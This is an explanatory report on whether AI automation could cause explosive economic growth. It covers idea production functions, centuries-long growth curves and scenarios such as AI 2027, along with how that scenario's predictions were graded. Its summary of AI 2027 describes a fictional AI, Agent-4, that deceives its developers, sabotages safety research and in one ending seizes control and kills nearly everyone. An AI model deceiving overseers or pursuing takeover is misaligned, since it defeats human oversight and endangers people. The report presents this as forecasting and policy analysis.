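For g to stay constant, L^λ has to grow as fast as A^β, so g equals λ/β times the growth rate of the number of researchers. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated in 2020 that λ/β is about one third, which means research effort has to grow by about 3 percent a year to keep technology growing by 1 percent a year.

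Now let machines replace the researchers. The number of machine researchers depends on how much capital the economy has, and capital tends to grow in line with output. As long as production still needs people, output is proportional to A × L, and for a constant workforce it is proportional to A. Replacing L in the idea production function with a quantity proportional to A gives:

g ∝ A^λ / A^β = A^(λ−β)

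A 1 percent improvement in technology funds 1 percent more machine researchers, which raises the growth rate by λ percent. The improvement also makes the next idea harder to find, which lowers the growth rate by β percent. Growth accelerates if λ/β is greater than 1.

With Bloom's estimate of one third, machine researchers fall far short of this, and technology would not even keep growing at a constant rate without population growth. If the population does grow, automated research raises the long-run growth rate of technology from a third of the population growth rate to a half. Trammell and Korinek still expect a temporary burst of growth. If AI software were as capable and efficient as a human brain, the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers in the world. The number of chips has been growing fast enough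 to double this capacity about every ten months.

The estimate of one third is also an average for a whole economy of human researchers. Average ability falls as more people enter research, while an AI company can run many copies of its best model. Adjusting for this raises the estimate to about three fifths. Studies of particular industries imply a higher λ/β, somewhat above 1 for the efficiency of AI software and about 5 for semiconductors. Neither figure accounts for advances in other fields. If chipmakers have benefited from advances in chemistry and optics, some of the progress credited to their own researchers came from elsewhere, and the true return is lower.

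The condition also becomes easier to meet when machines do more of the production. Suppose output is proportional to A × K^α, where K is capital and α is capital's share of income. If capital grows in line with output, it is proportional to A^(1/(1−α)), so better technology now pays for more than its own proportion of new machines. Growth accelerates if:

λ/β > 1 − α

At λ/β = 1/3, capital's share has to exceed two thirds. Partly automated production and automated research can therefore together cause an explosion that neither would cause alone. However, this version of the model sets σ to 1, so it has no weak links. If σ is below 1, capital's share can fall as machines become plentiful, and the condition may stop holding before growth has risen much.

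### Feedback between kinds of research

Better chips help software researchers, and better software helps to design chips. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) extends the one-sector model to a network of research fields. In the technological feedback loop, advances in one field directly help research in others. In the economic feedback loop, advances raise output, and the extra output funds more research. Growth becomes explosive (superexponential) if the two loops together are stronger than diminishing returns.

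Connections between fields can make growth accelerate even if each field would slow down on its own. Suppose that a 1 percent advance in software raises yearly progress by 0.7 percent in software and 0.4 percent in hardware, and that a 1 percent advance in hardware raises it by 0.7 percent in hardware and 0.4 percent in software. Software alone would grow more and more slowly, because a stock that is 1 percent larger needs 1 percent more progress a year to keep growing at the same rate, and it gets only 0.7 percent more. But if both fields advance by 1 percent, each gets 1.1 percent more progress, and both accelerate. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, express the general condition for acceleration with a matrix that lists how strongly an advance in each field raises progress in itself and in every other field. Growth accelerates if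 the matrix's dominant eigenvalue, which measures the combined strength of all these effects, is above 1. In the example it is 1.1.

In a simple simulation based on recent trends in AI progress, Davidson and colleagues automate all software research and 5 percent of the tasks in other sectors. Within six years, the model reaches a singularity, the point at which its equations give infinite values. They find that bottlenecks do not prevent this outcome if automation spreads to further tasks fast enough.

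The simulation models how the economy would respond if software research were fully automated, but it does not predict when that would happen. It does not directly conflict with Jones and Tonetti, whose slow path comes from machines taking over the remaining tasks at about the historical pace.

### How strong the AI research loop is now

Cunningham, Halperin and colleagues try to determine whether AI research has already reached self-sustaining acceleration, which they define as AI progress that keeps accelerating without growth in human researchers, training compute or any other outside input. Their main model is a loop with three links, and they estimate the strength of each.

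Research raises algorithmic efficiency, which is the inverse of the computing power that developers need to train a model of a given ability. Efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year, so 1 percent more research effort yields about 1 percent more efficiency. Better algorithms then make models more capable. A 1 percent gain in efficiency adds about 0.065 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI calculates from many tests. When more capable models make researchers more productive, the result is a feedback loop. For the loop to sustain itself, each extra point on the index has to raise research productivity by at least 15 percent, because 0.065 × 15 is about 1.

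Cunningham and colleagues' rough estimate, based on the productivity gains that AI engineers report, is 9 percent per point since coding agents appeared. A 1 percent gain in efficiency therefore leads to a further gain of about 0.6 percent. This feedback loop amplifies progress but dies out unless outside inputs keep growing. They add that the return has been rising and that their model does not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

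The conclusion could easily change with better data. The estimates of algorithmic progress they cite range from about 2.5-fold to tenfold a year. If the tenfold figure were right and nothing else changed, the threshold would fall from 15 percent to about 7 percent, and the loop would already sustain itself. Research inputs may also be growing faster than assumed, which would raise the threshold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used for internal coding work had grown a hundredfold in six months. In a note for METR (2026), an organisation that measures AI capabilities, two of the authors call the calibration "very loose" and write that they cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

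Anthropic reports in *When AI builds itself* that it delegates a growing share of AI development to AI systems, which speeds up its work, but that it does not yet have a system that could design and develop its own successor. This is consistent with a feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research, where the loop is strengthening but still incomplete.

Research has bottlenecks too. If training a model requires two processes and AI can speed up only one, the other still takes as long as before, and progress stalls after what Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt. Experiments could be such a bottleneck. They cite an estimate that OpenAI used only about 10 percent of its research computing power in 2024 for final training runs and the rest for experiments. If experiments need scarce chips, ten times as many virtual researchers may spend most of their time waiting to run them. Whitfill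 and Wu tried to measure how far extra researchers can make up for a shortage of chips, but their results were inconclusive.

Growth forecasts have the weakest evidence on how faster AI research would affect the economy. AI might become extremely good at improving algorithms, where a computer can quickly check whether a change works, and remain mediocre at work that is harder to judge. AI research would then accelerate without much effect on GDP. Cunningham and colleagues found little direct evidence of how much GDP rises when AI becomes more capable. They cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten saw no effect of AI on their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives surveyed expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 percent over the next three years.

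### Results that hold across models

Trammell and Korinek's review (revised 2025) finds a firmer result for automated production than for automated research, which attracts most of the attention. If machines can easily replace people throughout production, growth rises dramatically and labour's share of income falls towards zero under almost any standard assumptions, because people no longer limit how fast capital can usefully grow. Suppose machines produce half their own value in output each year, their owners reinvest 40 percent of that output, and 5 percent of the machines wear out. The stock of machines then grows by 15 percent a year (0.5 × 0.40 − 0.05) without any new ideas. If the machines also improve, growth is superexponential.

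Natural resources limit this result but may still allow very fast growth. Land, minerals and energy sources receive under 5 percent of income. If that share stays constant at 5 percent, growth stops accelerating and settles at 1/0.05, or 20, times the growth rate of TFP, compared with about 1.5 times today. TFP growth of 1 percent a year would then give output growth of 20 percent. This calculation assumes that σ between resources and everything else is 1. A resource that is a weak link, with a fixed supply and no good substitute, would eventually halt growth.

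The effect of automating research alone varies between models. In semi-endogenous models, it depends on λ/β. In some others, growth stays bounded however many machine researchers there are. One possible reason is that experiments have to run in sequence, so extra researchers soon stop helping. Another is that an innovation earns profits only until somebody improves on it, so firms have little reason to pay for research if that happens within weeks. But even when automated research cannot sustain faster growth, it could bring forward the date at which machines can do all production.

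The effect on wages is uncertain even with full automation. Wages can rise if machines become plentiful and people still complement them slightly, but fall if firms shift their equipment from workers to robots or if land becomes scarce. Trammell and Korinek describe what would follow from a given degree of automation, but they don't assign probabilities to any of these cases.

### Fitting the models to past data

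Calibration can show that a model is consistent with history, which is a real constraint. A model in which better computers quickly cause explosive growth across the whole economy must account for why decades of extraordinary progress in computing did not. Weak links provide an explanation, and Jones and Tonetti show that one set of parameters can fit the growth of the US economy, the incomes of capital and labour, and the estimated spread of automation all at once.

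But we cannot tell from past data whether the last few percent of tasks will ever be automated. The slow simulation fits the past equally well whether humans always do 3 percent of tasks or every task is eventually automated. Korinek and Suh also calibrated a task model to macroeconomic data, but they assumed that every task is automated within a set time, and that assumption accounts for much of the faster growth in their model.

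The research parameters have a similar problem. Bloom and colleagues could estimate the ratio of λ to β but not each one separately, and replacing people with machines might change one without changing the other. A large AI system can share information internally much faster than a group of people can, which could raise λ. It might also combine more existing ideas at once than a person can, which could lower β. The size of either effect can't be estimated from records of human research.

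AI companies already have some of the missing numbers. How strongly AI capability feeds back into research depends partly on the share of a laboratory's research budget spent on running AI models rather than on salaries and experiments. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on that share. They ask companies to publish it, along with the growth of algorithmic efficiency and the fraction of technical advances that come from AI. If companies published these figures regularly, economists could estimate the strength of this feedback directly and track whether it approaches the threshold.

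## Extrapolating from centuries of world output

Jones and Tonetti calibrated their growth model to US data since 1950, a period of fairly steady growth, but growth has not been steady over thousands of years. *Hyperbolic growth*, a post that uses estimates by the economist Brad DeLong, lists how long each doubling of world output took after the year 0. The first took 1,000 years and the next about 600. Later doublings took 200, 100, 40, 40 and 20 years, and the one that ended in 1975 took 15. The next was slower, at 20 years. Several forecasters have fitted curves to this history that, when extended into the future, imply growth far above 30 percent a year.

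### Hanson's growth modes

The economist Robin Hanson treats history as a few long periods of exponential growth with transitions between them. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 2000), he fitted this model to DeLong's output estimates, which he extended back to two million BC. His preferred version has three growth modes.

| Mode | Time for output to double | Became dominant | Speed-up over the previous mode | Doublings |
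|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2,000,000 BC | about 150 times | 8.9 |
| Farming | 909 years | about 4900 BC | about 250 times | 7.6 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | AD 2020 | about 140 times | more than 9.2 |

The speed-up for hunting is relative to the growth of animal brains, whose maximum size doubled about every 34 million years.

World output was doubling about every 15 years when Hanson wrote, much more slowly than the 6.3 years in the table. He attributes the difference to a gradual transition to industry, in which the new mode would overtake the old one only around 2020. If so, growth should have been climbing towards 11.6 percent a year. Instead, by the figures in *Hyperbolic growth*, output took more than 20 years to double after 1995.

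Hanson assumes that the next mode's speed-up will resemble earlier ones. If the next mode grows 140 times faster than industry, output doubles every 2.3 weeks, and if it grows 250 times faster, every 1.3 weeks. To estimate when the transition will come, he assumes that each mode lasts for a similar number of doublings. Industry has already had more doublings than hunting or farming did, so by that comparison the transition should have come in 1976 or 1996. Comparing industry with brain growth, which went through 16 doublings, gives a future date of 2072, but this comparison is loose because brain size isn't economic output.

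Hanson's estimates of the next doubling time range from a week to four years, a factor of about 200. In *Long-Run Growth Trends* (Hanson 1998), he put it between one month and four years. A simpler model in the 2000 paper, which adds the modes together, gives 0.05 to 4 years. In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, he gives a week to a month, although the ratios in that article, applied to a 15-year doubling time, imply three weeks to three months. All of these estimates rest on a handful of past transitions.

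Hanson also tested both models on data up to 1900. The simpler one predicted that output would grow 35-fold by 2000, close to the actual 37-fold. His preferred model, which gives the faster forecasts, predicted only 22-fold growth.

### Roodman's accelerating curve

A different reading of the same history is that growth speeds up continuously as the economy gets larger, rather than moving through separate modes. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a curve with this kind of accelerating growth to world population. The curve reached infinity on Friday 13 November 2026. The actual population growth rate peaked at 2.1 percent in 1968 and has since fallen by half.

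David Roodman, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, applied the idea to output and added chance. His equation, in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman 2020), amounts to:

growth rate = s × Y^B + δ + random shock

Y is world output, and s reflects how much of it the economy reinvests and how productive that investment is. The negative constant δ represents the loss of knowledge and equipment over time. The shocks stand for plagues, wars and inventions that come early or late. B measures how strongly the size of the economy affects its growth rate. If B is zero, growth is exponential, apart from the shocks.

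Roodman estimates B at 0.55. Setting aside δ and the shocks, each doubling of output raises the growth rate by about 46 percent, so the next doubling takes 68 percent as long. If one doubling takes 20 years, the next takes about 14 and the one after that about 9. At that pace, infinitely many doublings fit into about 63 years, which is why the curve reaches infinity on a definite date.

When fitted to output from 10,000 BC to 2019, the model gives a median explosion date of 2047, with a 95 percent range of 16 years either side. It puts the chance that output never explodes at about 1 in 10⁶⁹. Davidson reports in *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* that the model gives a 50 percent chance of annual growth reaching 30 percent by 2043. All these figures assume that the model's equation is correct.

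Roodman's model is probably wrong for recent decades. On the smooth curve that leads to 2047, growth in 2019 would be about 6.5 percent. World output doubled between 2000 and 2019, which is 3.7 percent a year. The model forecasts from the latest level of output without considering its recent growth rate, so it predicts an immediate return to the curve. The projected date therefore moves later as new data arrive.

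| Curve | Data up to | Date of infinity |
|---|---|---|
| Von Foerster and colleagues, population | about 1960 | 2026 |
| Hanson's best single accelerating curve, output | 2000 | 2004 |
| Roodman's model with DeLong's output series | 2000 | 2022 |
| Roodman's model with his own series | 2000 | 2031 |
| Roodman's model with his own series | 2019 | 2047 |

Adding nineteen years of data moved Roodman's date back by sixteen years. The date also depends on which observations he includes. If the series starts a million years ago, the median date is 2041 with one observation per decade after 1950, and 2060 with annual observations.

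Roodman takes the infinity as a sign that the model leaves out something that will eventually matter. In one simulation, he added natural resources that production uses up, and output shot up and then collapsed to zero. He thinks the world economy is less stable than two centuries of steady growth suggest, and that it could boom or crash.

### Output before 1500

Nobody measured world output before modern times, so the early figures are largely guesses. Roodman starts with 4 million people in 10,000 BC, each living on $400 a year. For the years 1, 1000 and 1500 he uses estimates by the economic historian Angus Maddison, and he fills the gaps by assuming that income rose and fell with population. The series before 1500 is therefore mostly a population estimate multiplied by a nearly constant income. It shows average income falling slightly between 1300 and 1400, although European incomes probably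 rose after the Black Death.

DeLong's series, which Hanson used, has further problems. DeLong estimated early incomes from population growth, using a relationship he found in 19th- and early 20th-century data. He also added an extra fourfold rise in output between 1800 and 2000 to allow for better and more varied goods. Roodman objects that goods also improved before 1800. Adjusting only the last two centuries makes the acceleration look sharper.

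These errors hardly affect Roodman's date. He assumes a possible error of 100 percent for 10,000 BC, 75 percent for the year 1 and 25 percent for 1700. Shifting the whole series up or down in line with these margins moves the median date only to 2043 or 2050. But this test moves all the early figures in the same direction, so it cannot show whether growth rose smoothly or in steps, which is the main disagreement between Roodman and Hanson.

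Better data from later centuries favour growth in steps, at least for the industrial revolution. In *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), Roodman refitted his model to the data before each date and compared its forecast with actual output. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was above the 90th percentile of the forecasts, while the four observations since 1990 were all low relative to the forecasts.

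### People, ideas and output

A curve doesn't explain why growth accelerated or whether it could do so again. The usual explanation starts with ideas, which any number of people can use at once. An economy that doubles its people and tools can double its output using the ideas it already has. The extra people also come up with new ideas, so output more than doubles. For most of history, extra output mainly fed a larger population, which had more ideas and so raised output further. In 1993, Michael Kremer tested a model of this kind on population estimates spanning a million years.

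The demographic transition, the shift to smaller families as countries grew richer, broke the loop. Roodman cites UN figures showing that births per woman worldwide fell from 4.97 in the early 1950s to 2.47 in the late 2010s. Extra output now raises incomes but no longer increases the population. In Hear This Idea's *Tamay Besiroglu on Explosive Growth from AI*, Besiroglu, a researcher at Epoch AI, argues that this is why growth stopped accelerating and settled near the population growth rate.

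The explanation doesn't fit the United States perfectly. US population growth fell from 2.9 percent a year in the 1820s to 0.7 percent in the 2010s, but income per person kept growing at about the same rate. A rising share of people working in research could have offset the slower population growth, though that share can't rise forever.

AI could restore the loop if it can do people's work. Output would buy chips, the chips would run AI workers, and those workers would produce ideas that raise output. Hanson points out that copying a machine mind would be cheap, so an owner could train a few machine minds intensively and copy the best one, while every human worker takes decades to raise and educate.

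Tom Davidson, then a colleague of Roodman's, made this argument in a 2021 report. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) review it and add figures in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*. If AI can replace all labour, the economy easily meets the acceleration condition from Trammell and Korinek's idea production function. The condition is that a 1 percent increase in capital, including AI workers, raises output by more than 0.68 percent. Achieving that increase by building exact copies of existing workplaces and their AI staff would raise output by 1 percent.

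Erdil and Besiroglu also show that growth could exceed 30 percent a year without any new ideas, if AI workers are cheap enough:

cost of one AI worker ≤ $150,000 × (share of output saved)^(10/7)

They estimate the cost at $15,000 per worker, based on the price of computing and a rough figure for how much computing the human brain does. At that cost, the economy would have to save 20 percent of its output, which is an ordinary rate. At $30,000 it would have to save 32 percent, and at $150,000 all of it. The result therefore depends on AI software being about as efficient as the brain, and the brain figure is a guess. The formula also leaves out land and energy, which Erdil and Besiroglu list among the possible bottlenecks.

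Erdil and Besiroglu report that Davidson gave explosive growth a 30 percent chance this century if sufficiently advanced AI is developed. They put the chance of widespread automation followed by explosive growth by 2100 at about 50 percent. Their figure is higher even though it allows for the possibility that such AI never arrives. Both numbers are judgments, and they warn against high confidence in theirs, partly because governments might restrict AI. But they think their argument would hold even if the population explanation of past growth were wrong. It depends on what AI workers would cost and produce, so poor data on the year 1000 do little to weaken it.

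### Two centuries of steady growth

The strongest evidence against a coming acceleration is the steady growth of the richest countries. US income per person has grown by an average of 1.7 percent a year since 1820, a period that saw the spread of railways, electricity and computers. A forecaster who predicted at any point that growth would continue at the same rate would have done well.

Economic theory offers only limited support for this steadiness. Solow's model produces constant growth because it assumes that technology and population grow at constant rates. Roodman shows that if output affects every input, growth almost never settles at a constant positive rate, but speeds up or dies away. Growth has been steady for two centuries, but the earlier record, though flawed, shows that it need not be. We cannot infer from that record when the steady pattern will end, or whether growth will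 then be faster or slower.

Growth could be slower. In *Additive Growth*, Philippon (2023) finds that TFP rises by roughly constant amounts instead of constant percentages, and that these amounts increased around 1650, 1830 and 1930. If TFP starts at 100 and gains one unit a year, it grows by 1 percent at first but by only 0.5 percent once it reaches 200. Without another such increase, TFP growth would keep slowing in percentage terms.

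William Nordhaus looked for early signs of acceleration in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, a paper he first circulated in 2015. In his model, "singularity" means a sharp and continuing rise in growth driven by information technology. The post *Failed Singularity Model* describes a typical simulation, in which the workforce is constant, technology makes capital 10 percent more effective each year, and the elasticity of substitution between labour and information capital is 1.25. Because the elasticity is above 1, the economy can keep replacing labour with increasingly cheap computing. Capital's share of income rises, and growth accelerates without any acceleration in innovation.

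Nordhaus derived six signs that an economy approaching a singularity should show, and the evidence for four of them went against a singularity. Productivity growth, for example, should have been rising but was slowing. Another of the signs is that capital's share of income heads towards 100 percent. Nordhaus concluded that the singularity was not near, and the forum post *Are we approaching the singularity?* reports his conclusion as no singularity before 2100.

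More recent figures for US business are similar. TFP growth in 2025 was below its average since 1950, and capital's share of income has risen but is still far from 100 percent. The shrinking share of income going to computers also suggests that Nordhaus's model, with its elasticity above 1, doesn't describe computing so far. AI that could do most jobs would change that elasticity, but we can't tell by how much from past data on computers.

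Nordhaus's tests would also give little warning of the kind of transition Hanson describes. In Hanson's illustration, a new growth mode raises the growth rate by less than 0.4 percent in 2040, too little for any statistical agency to detect. It becomes noticeable in 2041, when it raises the rate by 6 percent, for example from 3.0 to 3.2 percent a year. By 2047 the economy has grown by a larger factor than in the previous two million years.

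## Narrative scenarios of rapid AI progress

GDP statistics would give little warning of an acceleration as sudden as the one in Hanson's illustration. Scenario writers look for earlier signs in what AI systems can do and how companies and governments respond, then use them to write a story of what could happen next. Military and corporate planners have used such stories since the 1950s, though mostly for a different purpose.

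### Scenarios that test plans

Herman Kahn, a strategist at the RAND Corporation, described in detail how a nuclear war might begin, escalate and end. He wanted to see whether American plans would hold up in each case, including those officials preferred not to think about. The oil company Shell adopted the method around 1970. Its planner Pierre Wack described a future in which oil exporters restrict supply and prices jump, so Shell's managers had already considered such a shock when one came in October 1973. Shell attached no probabilities to its scenarios. If one had been rated at 60 percent, managers might have planned for it and ignored the others.

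The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, followed this tradition in *Advanced AI Possible Futures*. Its staff listed 25 factors that could shape AI, then kept nine that were as independent of one another as possible. Each is a yes-or-no question, such as whether AI at least triples the speed of AI research, or whether the United States and China both launch huge national AI projects. The nine questions have 2⁹, or 512, possible sets of answers. The staff discarded the sets they considered inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant and sorted the rest into about ten groups. One rule, which excludes a US–Chinese race in a world where AI cannot speed up AI research, removes 128 sets by itself.

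The Centre calls its scenarios "not predictive", and counting them would give misleading odds. It left out futures in which powerful open models circulate without large-scale misuse, which it considers plausible, because it thinks policymakers have more need to prepare for misuse. Growth is not among the nine factors, and the Centre treats job losses as a consequence of the other factors. In the OECD's simpler scenarios for 2030, AI progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates.

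### How AI 2027 was written

The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, says its goal for the scenario *AI 2027* was predictive accuracy. Kokotajlo told the writer Jasmine Sun that this goal separates it from fiction, which people write to entertain or to prove a point. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the text to make it more entertaining, but the events are the group's best guess. In a footnote, the group says it hopes they don't happen.

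The group wrote the first period, up to mid-2025, then asked what would follow, and continued period by period to an ending. It then discarded the draft and started over. It also ran about 25 tabletop exercises, in which participants act out the decisions of companies and governments, and collected comments from more than 100 people. Many of the scenario's numbers come from separate forecasts, including when AI will automate coding and how fast progress will be after that.

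Writing a scenario step by step forces the writers to make choices that a growth model can leave open. If Chinese spies steal an AI model in February 2027, the writers have to decide what the White House does in March. AI Futures Project reports that working this way made it notice questions it had not considered. Each added detail also makes the whole story less likely. Eli Lifland, one of the writers, said on the podcast AXRP, in *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), that they tried to make the story as plausible as they could at that level of detail.

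The title also misleads some readers about the date. In a November 2025 note, the group explains that 2027 was its single most likely year for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the cognitive work people do. The writers' median dates were somewhat later. A forecast can peak in 2027 and still have more than half its probability in later years.

The later parts of the scenario rest on weaker evidence. Up to the end of 2026, the group mostly extended existing trends in computing power, algorithms and test results. From 2027 the scenario depends on AI speeding up its own development, for which there is no past trend to extend. The group thinks the progress it describes for 2027 could plausibly happen up to five times faster or slower, so twelve months of events could take anywhere from ten weeks to five years.

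In 2021 Kokotajlo wrote a shorter scenario covering the years to 2026, which AI Futures Project credits with predicting export controls on AI chips and training runs costing $100 million. The scenario also got many things wrong, and a list of correct predictions chosen by his own organisation is weak evidence of forecasting skill.

### From automated coding to superintelligence

*AI 2027* follows OpenBrain, a fictional US company that trains AI systems to do AI research. The story measures their effect with an "AI R&D progress multiplier". A multiplier of 3 means the company improves its algorithms as much in one month as it would in three months without AI.

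| Date in the story | What OpenBrain's AI can do | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Solve well-specified coding problems | 1.5 |
| January 2027 | Nearly match the best engineers at designing and running experiments | 3 |
| March 2027 | Code better than any person | 4 |
| June 2027 | Do most of the research | 10 |
| August 2027 | Surpass people at all AI research | 25 |
| September 2027 | Run as 300,000 researchers at 50 times human speed | 50 |

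By December 2027 the company has a superintelligence, an AI much better than the best person at every cognitive task.

The story includes bottlenecks in research. In March 2027, OpenBrain has the equivalent of 50,000 copies of the best human coder, each working at 30 times normal speed, but its algorithms improve only four times as fast as usual because coding is just one part of research and experiments still need chips. In June, algorithms improve 10 times as fast as usual, while computing power grows at its usual pace. If each normally contributes half of AI progress, the total speeds up by a factor of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 1 = 5.5, close to the story's figure of about 5.

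These are weak links like those in Jones and Tonetti's model, but here they come to constrain progress less within months, mainly because the AI acquires "research taste", the judgment of which experiments are worth running.

The group dated each stage by estimating how long people alone would need to reach it, then dividing by the speed-up from AI. The step from superhuman coding in March to superhuman research in August takes five months. With an average speed-up of about 10 times, that equals four years of unaided work. The dates therefore depend on two guesses, how much work remains and how much AI will speed it up, and an error in either shifts every later date.

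Progress can also reach a limit despite a high multiplier. In the group's example, researchers halve the cost of training a given model once a year until AI makes them 100 times faster. The cost then halves every 3.65 days, but perhaps only five to ten times before it approaches a limit. Cunningham and colleagues estimated that the feedback from AI to AI research is still too weak to sustain itself, so the scenario depends on that feedback becoming much stronger by 2027.

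OpenBrain's lead in AI technology gives it political power because the United States is competing with China. After Chinese spies steal one of its models, the White House places military and intelligence staff in the company. By August 2027, officials worry that AI could undermine nuclear deterrence. In September, researchers find signs that their newest system, Agent-4, is deceiving them and sabotaging safety research. Stopping would let the Chinese project, which is two months behind, catch up. The story then splits into two branches over whether a committee of company and government officials decides to stop.

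### Two endings and one boom

In the first ending, the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4, and Agent-4 then designs a successor loyal to Agent-4. That successor wins the trust of officials and gains control of the economy and the military. In 2029 it merges with its Chinese counterpart under a sham peace treaty, and in 2030 the merged system kills nearly everyone with biological weapons. In the other ending, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down. Outside experts expose Agent-4's lies, and the company shuts it down and builds systems whose reasoning people can read. These lead to a superintelligence that stays under the control of a small committee of people.

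GDP growth in 2028 is "stratospheric" in both the race and slowdown endings of the AI Futures Project's scenario. Governments create special economic zones where ordinary regulations don't apply, and AI systems direct people and robots in building factories. Robot production reaches a million a month that year. Displaced workers receive a basic income, and wealth inequality soars in the slowdown ending.

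The group doesn't give a growth rate for GDP, but it says that growth speeds up by about 1.5 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 32, over a few years. That would raise today's 3 percent growth to 95 percent a year, doubling the world economy roughly every twelve months. This matches the group's estimate that the robot economy in the zones could double in about a year without outside trade.

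The case for a one-year doubling time consists mostly of analogies. A car factory produces its own weight in cars in less than a year, and the US economy switched quickly from making cars to making aircraft in the Second World War. Plants and insects can double in weeks. The car factory comparison is weaker than it sounds, because the factory assembles parts made by thousands of other firms. A robot economy would have to reproduce the suppliers, mines and power stations too.

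In the earlier example of a fully automated economy, the stock of machines grew by 15 percent a year. With the same wear, it would double in a year if machines produced 1.3 times their own value annually instead of half, and their owners reinvested 80 percent of output instead of 40. Superintelligent engineers might achieve this, but the scenario doesn't show that they would.

The story's economy is much less dramatic in 2026. The US stock market rises 30 percent, the total cost of owning the AI hardware in use worldwide reaches $1 trillion, and OpenBrain's annual revenue is $35 billion. Junior programmers have trouble finding work. None of this requires GDP to grow unusually fast.

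### Faster and slower accounts

Leopold Aschenbrenner, another former OpenAI researcher, forecast comparable growth in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays from June 2024. He thinks the economy could grow by 30 percent a year or more, possibly doubling several times a year, once AI automates its own research and then physical work. Two doublings a year would be growth of 300 percent. He cites the industrial revolution and other people's growth models as support, but also lists frictions that could hold back GDP, such as laws that require human doctors and lawyers. *Situational Awareness, a Two-Year Scorecard*, a forum post, notes that he called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible". It places him well inside the aggressive tail of forecasters but observes that other forecasts have been moving towards his.

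The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue the opposing view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish between inventing better AI methods, developing useful products, and adopting those products. Laboratories can invent methods quickly, but organisations have to change how they work before they benefit from a new product, as factories did with electric motors. Adoption is slower still in medicine and other fields where errors are dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect even very large economic effects to take decades.

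Slow adoption hardly affects the first part of *AI 2027*, because until mid-2027 the AI central to the scenario works inside a single company, OpenBrain. A hospital that takes ten years to change its procedures doesn't delay OpenBrain's research. Slow adoption is a stronger objection to the events of 2028, when governments waive their rules and let AI direct the construction of factories across whole regions. If governments refused, the scenario could still have a superintelligence in 2027, but it would not have extremely fast growth in 2028.

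AI Futures Project's more recent scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, has governments deliberately slow AI down. Axios, in *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence* (2026), describes it as a plan to delay superintelligence until 2040, and reports that US Vice President JD Vance read the earlier scenario. GDP still grows by about 85 percent a year by 2032–33, according to Rodriguez and Cox's summary of an interview with Kokotajlo. That is almost thirty times today's growth rate. *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* stresses that Plan A is a proposal and not a prediction. Plan A's writers give it, or something like it, a 5 to 20 percent chance of happening.

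### Grading the predictions

*AI 2027* is specific enough to check against events. In early 2026, the AI Futures Project published the first results of checking its own scenario. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* estimates that progress in 2025 ran at about 65 percent of the pace in the scenario.

The graders scored each numerical prediction for pace, where 1 means on schedule and 0.5 means half as fast. They combined the scores within categories, such as computing power or company finances, and then across categories. Depending on the details, this gives 58 to 66 percent of the predicted pace. Combining the 15 predictions directly gives a mean of 75 percent and a median of 84 percent, because seven of them concern computing power, which mostly kept up. The graders prefer the lower range because most of their uncertainty is about how capable AI becomes with a given amount of computing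 power, and they didn't want seven similar predictions to dominate the result.

| Prediction for 2025 | In the story | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Annualised revenue of the leading company | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June | October |
| Lead over the nearest US rival | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

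The prediction for the coding test was the furthest off. The best score was 72 percent when the scenario began, and it rose by 2.5 points instead of the predicted 13. The prediction for the time horizon was closer. The time horizon is the length of task that AI can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. At 80 percent success, it grew slightly faster than in a central version of the group's forecast.

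The score for how much AI speeds up research is harder to interpret, because a wrong starting point counts as slow progress even if the speed-up has been growing quickly. AI Futures Project says it overestimated this speed-up in early 2025, before METR published a trial in which AI tools slowed programmers down. By its revised estimate, AI sped up research about as much in late 2025 as the story had assumed for the start of the year. In a reply on the blog Second Thoughts, someone involved in the grading attributes the category's low score of 17 percent mostly to this correction.

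The graders convert the score into dates by dividing the scenario's timeline by 0.65. The scenario goes from fully automated coding to superintelligence during 2027, or 21 to 32 months after its publication in April 2025. The adjusted range is 32 to 49 months, or late 2027 to mid-2029. The graders also expect growth in computing power and staff to slow, which moves the period to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

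The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), by Kokotajlo, Lifland and their colleague Brendan, regraded the scenario in August 2026 and put the pace at 70 to 90 percent. Some of the rise probably reflects real progress, since AI Futures Project had reported in an earlier update that AI coding advanced faster than it expected over three to five months. But the August grade leaves out the mid-2025 test scores, including the bad miss on SWE-bench, and the late-2025 predictions about computing power, so it doesn't show how much of the increase comes from faster progress and how much from the change in what the group graded.

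Some of the story's political predictions have been wrong. In the story, China is merging its AI companies into one national effort by mid-2026, but the group sees no sign of this. The group also predicted that OpenBrain would be secure against insiders and the best criminal hackers, but it doubts that the real companies are. Its largest numerical error was its forecast of how many people would regard AI as an important issue, a number that has not risen in the survey it chose.

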